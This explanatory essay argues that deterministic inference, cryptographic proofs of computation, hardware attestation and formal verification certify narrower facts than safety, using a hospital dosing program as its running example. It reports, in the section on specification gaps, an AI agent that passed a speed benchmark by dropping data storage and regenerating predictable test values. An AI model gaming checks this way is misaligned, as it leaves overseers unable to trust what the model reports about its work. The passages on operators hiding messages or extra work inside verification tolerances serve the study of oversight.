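# Category errors in proposals to make AI safe through determinism, cryptography, ledgers or formal proof

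## What does a guarantee about an AI system actually guarantee?

A guarantee about an AI system is a claim that a stated property holds whenever certain stated assumptions are met. Software engineers, cryptographers and specialists in formal methods (the mathematical study of whether programs do what their designers specified) have proposed such guarantees as a way to make AI safe. Some proposals would make a system's behaviour exactly repeatable. Others would prove facts about its computations, keep a record of its actions that nobody can change undetected, or prove that it obeys a written rule. Each of these methods establishes a fact about the system, but often not the one people want to know, such as whether the system will hurt them.

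### Models, agents and the tools of proof

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Repeating this step produces whole answers. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set by training. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. Developers seldom offer the public a bare model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with parts such as user interfaces and content filters. In its terms, an AI agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. Something true of the weights is therefore not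 necessarily true of the system or agent that runs on them.

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length string from any file, and nobody can in practice find two different files with the same string. If someone downloads a set of weights and computes a hash that matches the one the developer published, they can be confident that they have the developer's file. A digital signature ties a file or message to the holder of a secret key, who uses the key to compute the signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key for exactly those bytes, but this check does not show whether the message is true.

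A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. Unlike a description, which should be changed if it doesn't match its subject, a specification is the standard against which programmers correct the program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, the philosopher Raymond Turner calls this authority "correctness jurisdiction". A formal proof proceeds from stated axioms by fixed rules, so a computer can check each step. Formal verification uses such proofs to show that a formal description of a system meets its specification. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a tester can try only finitely many and may miss one that fails.

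A verifier, the procedure that issues the certificate, is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found no approach that was both sound and complete while also coping with large systems, keeping the formal symbols tied to their meaning, and leaving the agent useful. "Sound" has a different meaning for a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. A world model is sound if every statement in it is true.

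### Category mistakes

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, introduced the category mistake with the example of a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices and then asks where the University is. The visitor assumes the University is another such place, when it is the way those places are organised. Ryle was more interested in mistakes made by competent people, such as John Doe, who can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer in some discussions and still be baffled that he never meets this taxpayer in the street.

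A category error here means treating a property of one kind of thing (a run, a record, a text, a model) as if it were a property of another kind, usually effects on people. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of the term, but arguments about computers need a looser sense than theirs. The stock examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* are sentences like "The number two is blue", which sound odd in a way that a plain falsehood such as "2 + 2 = 5" does not. "The proof is correct, so the program is safe" is meaningful, unlike a remark about the colour of a number, but it treats the correctness of a proof as if it were the safety of a program, which depends on what happens to the people who use it.

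### A medication program with a flawless proof

Suppose that a hospital uses a program to advise on medicines. A nurse enters the drug and the patient's age and weight, and the program prints a daily dose. A table gives the highest permitted dose for each combination. Write d(x) for the dose that the program prints on entry x, and L(x) for the table's limit. A computer-checked proof establishes that

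d(x) ≤ L(x) for every entry x.

This is the verified property: what the mechanism actually establishes. The property at stake is what people want to be assured of, here that the dose will not harm the patient. Let T(p) be the largest dose that patient p can safely take, and x_p the entry for that patient. Then a large part of the property at stake is

d(x_p) ≤ T(p) for every patient p.

Connecting the two requires a further claim, called a bridging premise, that the table's limit never exceeds what the patient can take. In symbols, L(x_p) ≤ T(p) for every patient p. The conclusion then follows because d(x_p) ≤ L(x_p) ≤ T(p).

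Suppose a patient has kidney disease. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so when they work badly, a drug can build up even at ordinary doses. The table has no column for kidney function. It permits 1,000 milligrams a day and the program prints 800, but this patient can safely take only 400. The patient is harmed even though the proof is still valid. The table serves as a small world model, and it is unsound because it omits kidney function. More work on the proof would not have helped, since the program receives the same entry for this patient as for a healthy one of the same age and weight.

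The specification also permits doses that are too low. A program that prints zero for every patient never exceeds a limit, but patients who need the drug would suffer. *The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) gives an arithmetical example of the same problem. A programmer specifies that, given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C, and proves that it does. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer wanted 2 and 7 but forgot to rule out the trivial answer, and ruling out 1 would still allow −1 and −14.

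The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, put the general pattern into a formula:

E, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, which states what the customer wants to be true of the machine's surroundings. S is the specification, which covers only the events and states that the machine and its surroundings share. E, the bridging premise, states how the surroundings behave regardless of the machine. If the machine satisfies S and E is true, R follows from these alone. In Jackson's example, the customer wants a lift to stop level with the floor, but the machine can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so a machine that cuts the motor at the signal leaves the car a quarter of an inch low. If wear increased that stopping distance to 14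 inches, the software would still meet its specification, but the car would stop nearly six inches too high.

### Errors of reasoning and errors of fact

Someone who concludes from the hospital's proof that the patient is safe may be making any of three mistakes, each of which needs a different answer. The first is a category error, in which the person takes "proved correct" to be what safety means, so that no further question about patients seems to arise. The second is a missing premise. The person may know that a proof about the table is not a proof about the patient, but argues from one to the other without stating that the table's limits must suit every patient. The third is a false premise. The hospital might write in the manual, "We assume that the table's limits are safe for every patient we admit." Its reasoning is then valid, but the assumption is false because the limits are unsafe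 for some patients with kidney disease.

Only the category error and the missing premise are errors of reasoning. A false or untested premise is a factual problem, which can be addressed with evidence or a narrower claim, such as one restricted to patients whose kidney tests are normal. When a proposal states its premise, critics should assess that premise rather than call the proposal a category error.

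In a long-running dispute over program verification, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that algorithms are suitable for deductive proof because they are logical structures, but programs are not, because they are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes this as a charge of "category error" and answers that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models and use them to predict what real objects do. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson's position is stronger, because once a verifier states the premise that the machine executes the program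 as the proof assumes, engineers can test it like any other empirical claim. Fetzer's objection still applies to people who leave that premise out.

### From value to machine

The dose example depended on one premise, but a working system usually depends on several, one for each step between what people care about and the electronics that act on it. In Smith's military example, the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, and several contracts later a technician writes code that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a particular wire. Four steps are enough for most purposes.

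| Link | What has to hold | In the medication program |
|---|---|---|
| Value to specification | The written rule captures what people care about | "Do not harm the patient" becomes "never exceed the table's limit" |
| Specification to model of the world | The terms of the rule carry the facts on which its purpose depends | Age, weight and a limit stand in for a living body |
| Model to code | The program obeys the rule in every case that the model contains | No entry produces a dose above the limit |
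| Code to running machine | The hardware executes the program as written | The computer on the ward prints the number that the code defines |

The hospital's proof covers only the link from model to code. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for software that AI agents write. It describes three gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what stakeholders intend and what the requirements state. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. The evaluation gap occurs when the checking procedure accepts a program that breaks the stated requirements within the assumed environment. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, provided that the proof-checking software is correct, but it doesn't change the other two.

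One of their cases shows how an agent can exploit a gap in a specification. The agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. Its version delivered about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark's test values were predictable, so the new program kept a seed and regenerated them on demand. Nobody had specified that the store must keep the data its clients give it.

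The link between model and world can fail with no AI involved. On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack because the rising moon was reflecting the station's radar. Smith sees no reason to expect that a proof of the software's correctness would have revealed the problem, since the designers' model did not include the moon. Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, makes the stronger claim that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is even approximately right, a proof that covers only the link from model to code does not address most of the danger.

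Engineers who do formal verification tend to know what their proofs leave out. A developer of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof for all its functions, told Paulson that the team still tests the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the timing, and whether the interface is the one they meant to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that formal verification provides a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) drops this qualification when it says that formal verification of security properties provides guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended", although its examples are much narrower (an agent that can operate only within approved systems, limits on the removal of data) and it concedes that verification cannot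 eliminate all risks. A proof can show that a system behaves as specified, but whether it also behaves as intended depends on how well the specification captures the value behind it.

Some of these gaps can be closed. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where only the output, (x + y) mod 256, matters. The specification can state that exactly and the model can contain all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so both outer gaps close for this one property. A buyer who also cares about heat or power consumption would have to specify and model those separately.

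### Harm, fairness and honesty

The adder is an easy case because whether a sum is right doesn't depend on anyone's values. Likewise, two nurses with the same table will agree on whether 800 is below 1,000. Other properties are value-laden, meaning that nobody can apply them without judging what matters. If a drug cures an infection but permanently dulls the patient's hearing, whether it harmed the patient depends on how much the hearing counts against the cure, and on who gets to decide that. Fairness is also value-laden. When a ward has too little of a drug, equal shares, shares by need and shares by expected benefit are all recognisably fair, but they give different patients the dose. Honesty is often hard to judge because of omissions. A leaflet that contains only true sentences can still mislead, and judging whether it does requires deciding which risks the reader was entitled to hear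 about.

Some vague terms can be settled by convention. Jackson points out that even "flight" is an awkward term for an airline's software, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. The airline can choose either answer without wronging anyone. But people dispute what counts as harm, so choosing a definition means taking a side, and a program proved to follow that definition has the choice built in.

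De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened a well-known attack on program verification with a remark by the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone who replaces a vague intuitive idea with a precise definition intends to show that the two are the same. A formal proof cannot show this, because the intuitive idea is not formal. Automatic translation has not yet solved the problem. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, current methods for turning plain language into formal specifications mostly produce well-formed statements, but these often get the meaning wrong. How much of harm, fairness or honesty a specification can capture is a separate question.

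### Four families of proposal

Proposals to secure AI through guarantees differ in what they guarantee. Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same input always gives exactly the same output. Cryptographic proposals aim to show which computation took place. They use either a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else (such as the model's weights), or remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it is running. Ledger proposals log an agent's actions in a shared record, usually a blockchain, whose past entries nobody can alter unnoticed. Proposals for formal proof would show that a piece of software, a neural network or an agent meets a specification. The most ambitious of these, known as guaranteed safe AI, add a world model so that the proof can also cover the system's effects on its surroundings.

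## Does making an AI system deterministic make it safe?

Most public AI services do not offer deterministic inference, so their answers can vary even when users turn off all intentional randomness. Repeatability helps people investigate accidents, compare versions of a model and check what an operator ran. It does not make the output correct or harmless, because a deterministic system can repeat a dangerous answer exactly.

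### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and the software around it then picks one. Usually the software samples, which means it picks at random but gives more likely tokens a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same text.

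In practice it often doesn't, because of how computers add. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each addition, and the total can depend on the order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, illustrates this with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

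0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that it is lost to rounding. The same can happen with ordinary numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 then rounds up to about 1.0078. But if 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added.

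Rounding would not cause variation if the additions always came in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order changes mainly because of batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The routines that run on a graphics processor (GPU), known as kernels (unrelated to operating-system kernels), divide long sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the chip busy. The same prompt may therefore get different rounding errors at a busy hour and a quiet one. The lab rejected the common explanation that the variation comes mainly from GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, because a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns identical bits every time.

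To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but every later token depends on the text before it, so a harmless difference in wording can lead to a different answer.

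Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups when run in bfloat16. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both figures fell to zero with 32-bit arithmetic. The two models that don't produce long reasoning varied by less than two points on the same problems, even in bfloat16. Each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, which exaggerates the swings, and on a set of 500 problems the small reasoning model's standard deviation was only about one point.

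The cause was often a near-tie between two tokens. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is more precise arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues found that more than 90% of one model's answers to the 500 problems diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. But 32-bit inference takes twice the memory and time. They therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each multiplication, using 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference. Both methods make divergence rare but don't rule it out.

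Batch-invariant kernels prevent this variation on a given set-up because they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that this made SGLang process 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. It also slows down requests that don't need determinism. With 11 requests running together, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only 415 if a single request required a deterministic answer.

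An alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens quickly as usual and checks them before the user sees them. Every few dozen tokens, the same model recomputes the recent ones in a batch of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. The system releases the tokens if the two versions match. Otherwise it keeps the text up to the last match, adds the next token from the check and resumes from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results of the fast pass with those from the check, since small errors in them could change a later token. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Most requests needed no correction, because two candidate tokens are rarely so close that a small numerical difference changes which one is chosen.

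A third approach avoids floating-point arithmetic. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so a program that fixes its rounding rules and number sizes can produce the same bits on different kinds of processor. Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee this. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, ran a small language model on an Apple and an AMD processor and got identical outputs. He also split a 106-billion-parameter model across three machines, none of which had enough memory for all of it, and exactly matched a single machine's result. Karim claims no gain in speed, and the large model's integer weights take up 427 gigabytes. Converting a model to integers also changes it slightly. On a 512-token test, the integer and floating-point versions of the small model chose the same top token at 509 positions.

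These costs may not last. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that its V4 models run on batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead.

### Accidents and fair comparisons

Suppose that a hospital's AI agent recommends a dangerous dose. If its inference is deterministic, investigators can feed it the recorded input and get the same recommendation. They can then delete a line from the patient's notes and see whether the advice changes. Without determinism, the advice might change even when the input doesn't, so they couldn't be sure that the deletion caused the change. An agent also acts on web pages, database results and the time of day, so the hospital has to record these as well as the first prompt for investigators to replay the case faithfully.

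Determinism also prevents developers from mistaking rounding errors for progress when they compare two versions of a model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, cites research in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. But a repeatable score can still be unrepresentative, since a few points may come from near-ties that happened to produce correct answers. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers with enough resources run a model many times with random sampling and report the average with error bars. They recommend 32-bit arithmetic for those who rely on a single run at temperature zero.

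Determinism can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good answers, one program often generates the answers while another computes the adjustments. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the two programs rounded numbers differently. Making their results match bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

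### Checking that a declared computation took place

Repeatability also lets an outsider check an operator's claims. Suppose two rival countries agree to limit what their data centres do. An operator declares which model it ran, on what input and with what output, and an inspector repeats the calculation. If honest results can differ slightly, the inspector has to accept approximate matches, and a dishonest operator could hide messages or extra work within the permitted differences.

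*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors can often demand an exact match without requiring the operator to slow anything down. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran unmodified inference software on rented NVIDIA GPUs. When the hardware model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs were held fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different physical cards of the same model. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, because their kernels added numbers in whatever order the cores finished.

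Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' arithmetic on an ordinary processor, so that an inspector doesn't need the same chips. It copies the order of every addition and each chip's way of rounding. For exponentials, which GPUs only approximate, it uses a four-gigabyte table of the hardware's output for every possible 32-bit input. A language model is made up of two main kinds of block. The program reproduced every intermediate value in one kind on four types of GPU, and it matched all 71 million values tested in the other, the attention block.

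For such a check, the operator must record five things:

- the hardware model
- the exact weights
- how it divided the work between GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The inspector also needs to know the sampling settings to reproduce the choice of tokens. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and in Cankaya's tests the other users' words never affected the result.

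Inspectors don't need to repeat everything. If an operator falsifies a fraction p of its records and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in 1,000 is falsified and 3,200 are checked, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96%. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could do this checking continuously, however much the operator computes. But if only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. Random checks therefore suit agreements about large amounts of computing better than cases where a single run could do serious damage.

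Cankaya's emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models, although Cankaya expects the extension to need no new kinds of arithmetic. It also covers only inference on NVIDIA chips, not training. Karim's integer system likewise lets anyone recompute an honest run, but he leaves a guarantee against a dishonest server to future work. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared model produced the declared output from the declared input, so a dangerous recommendation could also pass the check.

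### The Determinism Thesis

The strongest claim for determinism is the "Determinism Thesis" of 2026, which holds that outsiders can independently verify a trust property only if inference is platform-deterministic, meaning that it gives the same bits on any hardware. The argument starts with an inspector who doesn't trust the operator and so has to repeat the computation. A mismatch proves the operator's report false only if honest runs never differ. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which tested AI software that works offline, draws the same conclusion about exact verification and found that none of the set-ups it measured was reproducible to the bit. *EigenAI* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes over what a model computed, relies on bit-exact inference for this reason.

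The thesis is too broad as a claim about what is necessary. In Cankaya's work, GPU outputs differed in their exact bits across hardware, but an inspector who knew the configuration could still check them exactly. The pattern of rounding errors can also expose an operator who lies about its chips or software. If an operator reduces this variation by switching to batch-invariant kernels, outsiders can verify less, because they can no longer tell the batch size from the output.

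Some useful checks do not require exact repetition at all. Statistical methods that tolerate rounding differences can put an upper limit on how much information an operator could smuggle out, though they can't reduce it to zero. An outsider can also estimate how often a randomised system fails by running it many times. If 3,000 independent trials on typical inputs produce no failure, the failure rate on such inputs is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. And a fixed rule placed around a model can hold whatever the model does. Let m(x, r) be the dose that a model suggests for entry x when its random choices are r, and let L(x) be the dose table's limit, as before. If the software prints the smaller of the two, then

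min(m(x, r), L(x)) ≤ L(x) for every x and every r.

Anyone can check this inequality without knowing r. If only exact recomputation counted as independent verification, as a defender of the thesis could reply, the thesis would be true largely by definition. It is true, more narrowly, that an inspector can check a computation by repeating it exactly only if the result is determined by facts the inspector can obtain.

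### Reproducible, predictable, correct and harmless

The thesis is much harder to defend if it means that platform determinism is enough to make a system trustworthy. Reproducibility means that the same input x always gives the same result, f(x), but it doesn't restrict what that result is.

A deterministic system's output is not necessarily predictable in advance. A cryptographic hash function is deterministic, but in practice nobody can tell what it will return for a new file without computing it. Determinism does let someone rehearse by running tomorrow's exact prompt today. This works for a form letter but is much less useful for an agent, whose next input may be an email that nobody has written yet.

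A predictable output can still be incorrect, like the time on a stopped clock. Karim makes a similar point about his own system, whose exactness is "to the reference, not a better model". Whether an output is correct also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Giving a stalker someone's correct address does harm, while a wrong birthplace for Feynman would probably hurt nobody.

Consider a program on a children's ward that works out doses from dates of birth. Its calendar omits 29 February, so it treats anyone born on that day as a 40-year-old. For a date of birth b,

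f(b) = the right dose for the child's age, if b is not 29 February;

f(b) = 1,000 milligrams, if b is 29 February.

A toddler born on 29 February who can safely take 200 milligrams gets 1,000 milligrams every time, on any hardware. That date comes up once in 1,461 days, so if births are spread evenly, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen children has about a 50% chance of including none born on it. Repeating the test on the same children adds nothing, because a deterministic program gives the same answers again. The hospital could also replay its entire log and reproduce every dose, but the log would include the overdose only after a child born on 29 February had been admitted or a tester had entered the date.

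Determinism would make this fault easy to find by brute force. A tester could try each of the 1,461 dates once, whereas a program that behaved randomly would need many trials per date. Language models have far too many inputs for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Fixing the rounding also leaves near-ties, such as the one between "know" and "have", as close as before. The model will now choose the same word every time it sees that prompt, but a trivial change to the prompt could still make it choose the other word.

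Consistent errors can also be harder to notice. The blog post *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that users are more likely to suspect a problem when a model's mistakes vary, while a mistake that never changes can start to look like normal behaviour. It adds that an attacker can make more use of a security weakness that is reproducible than one that works only sometimes. The post still describes reproducibility as essential for research and regulation. But a nurse who doubts an answer and asks a deterministic system the same question again will get the same answer, and should not treat it as a second opinion.

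## What does a cryptographic proof about an AI computation show?

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, even to someone who can't see the model and doesn't trust its operator. That person can check the proof without repeating the computation. The proof doesn't show whether the answer is good, because an operator can prove a harmful model's computations just as easily as a safe one's.

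### Proving that a model gave an answer

Suppose that a company runs the hospital's dosing model on its own servers and wants to keep the weights secret. It first publishes a commitment to the weights w, which is a short string c that works like a sealed envelope. The company can't later pretend that the envelope held different weights, and if the commitment is of the hiding kind, nobody can work out the weights from it. The hospital then sends an input x, such as a patient's notes. The company runs the model, returns the output y and attaches a proof of this statement:

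there are weights w such that Com(w) = c and f_w(x) = y.

Com computes commitments, and f is the agreed way of running a model, including its rounding and its rule for choosing tokens. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the hospital learns only this statement from it.

To build the proof, the company turns the computation into a huge set of equations, which the verifier tests at random points. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a simple test for that shows why randomness helps. If the company claims that C is the product of A and B, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether

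Cr = A(Br).

This check takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Practical systems combine more elaborate tests of this kind, so the verifier never needs the weights. They also derive the random choices by hashing the company's earlier messages, which means the company can't choose them and anyone can check the finished proof later.

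*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of this kind in which each attempt at a false proof succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰³. Even after 2⁶⁰ attempts, the chance that any had succeeded would be less than one in eight trillion. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and modular arithmetic can make false sums look true (modulo 7, 3 + 5 = 1). Solberg therefore limits the size of every number in the computation so that no sum reaches the prime.

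The verifier also has to know that c belongs to the right model. *NanoZK* (2026) has the verifier compare c with the commitment for the model that the company announced. Solberg warns that this commitment must never come from the server. The client must also see the whole input, including any instructions the company puts before the question.

Small differences in what a proof covers matter. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer and the rule for when to stop. Without that rule, the company could cut off an answer after any word and still have a valid proof, so "Give 800 milligrams unless the patient has kidney disease" could become "Give 800 milligrams". According to Solberg, FlashProve, a system Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts a shortened reply, and by default each of its proofs checks only one token.

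### What the proofs cost

In late 2025 such proofs still looked impractical for long answers. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Sable instead runs the finished text through the model once, which works because the computation at each position depends only on the text before it.

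*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for a much larger model. The two systems ran on different GPUs, so their speeds are not directly comparable.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 44 tokens per second | About 110 tokens per second |
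| Size of a proof | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about six cents. That is 50 times as long as Solberg's own program takes to run the model, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard program. For FlashProve, Pogorelec reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times per GPU. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that a client could reconstruct them from about 19,000 proofs, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

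Both systems prove facts about a version of the model that uses only integers. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version and the original model agreed on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. An operator therefore has to serve the integer version, or its proofs will be about a model that its customers aren't using.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to avoid this by checking randomly chosen parts of the ordinary floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315.

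The proof system may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match.

### Proofs of training

A company can also prove how it produced the weights. It commits to the training data D, the starting weights w₀ and the random choices r, and then proves that

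w = T(w₀, D, r),

where T is the training procedure. In the simplest procedure, each step changes the weights by

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ, Bₜ).

Here Bₜ is the batch of data for that step, g is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The verifier learns that these weights came from the committed data by the stated procedure. If the company also proved that a certain book is not in D, it could show that it didn't train this model on the book. Neither proof would show that the data are accurate, or that the company hasn't trained another model elsewhere.

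*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each figure covers a single challenge of 512 tokens, but developers train large models on trillions. At the slower rate, proving a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same equipment, so for now a verifier could test only a small sample of a large training run.

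### Attestation by trusted hardware

Remote attestation relies on a chip instead of a mathematical proof. When a server starts a program, the chip computes a hash of the software. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the software it expects. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old signature.

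If everything matches, the verifier learns that a genuine chip loaded that exact software. The report can cover the model too if the software hashes the weights as it loads them. The chip runs the model in the ordinary way, so the operator avoids the heavy computation needed to produce a proof.

But the verifier has to trust the hardware. Song points out that this includes the chip vendor's master keys, the chip's firmware and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

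### A valid proof for a harmful model

Suppose the dosing company trains a faulty model, which recommends 1,000 milligrams for a patient who can safely take 400. The company can commit to the model's weights and attach a valid proof to every overdose it recommends. The proof system is working properly when it accepts these proofs, because a complete proof system has to accept every true statement of the form f_w(x) = y. Such a statement is true whenever the model with weights w outputs y for input x, even if y is an unsafe dose. The company can commit to the weights without anyone checking whether they produce safe doses.

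The prover does the same work whether or not the text means anything. In Solberg's timings, a proof for a prompt of random tokens took 92.5 seconds, and one for a passage from Wikipedia took 92.3.

Attestation has the same limit, because a dangerous program also matches its own hash. Zero-knowledge proofs also remove a safeguard, because they hide the weights from anyone who might have inspected them. A hospital makes a category error if it takes a proof that the company computed a dose as claimed to mean that the dose is good for the patient. That conclusion also requires the premise that the committed model gives safe doses.

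### Proving a score

One natural repair is to prove something about the model's quality. The company could commit to its weights and then prove, without revealing them, that the model gets at least 98% of a set of test cases right. For n test cases with inputs xᵢ and correct answers aᵢ, the statement is

(number of cases where f_w(xᵢ) = aᵢ) / n ≥ 0.98.

*Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), by Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues, describes an early system for proving a model's accuracy. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, like a flow chart. For a tree with 1,029 nodes, the system took 250 seconds to prove the accuracy on 5,000 test cases, and the proof was about 287 kilobytes. Later work extended the idea to fairness scores and neural networks. *OATH* (2024), by Olive Franzese and colleagues, handles networks with tens of millions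 of parameters, still far fewer than today's language models have.

Such a proof is much more useful to the hospital than a proof of inference alone, because it rules out models that do badly on the test. But a model could pass with 4,900 of 5,000 cases right (98%) and still give the wrong dose to all 100 patients with kidney disease. The average counts all errors equally, so somebody has to decide whether to report kidney patients separately and whether an overdose should count for more than a dose that is slightly too low.

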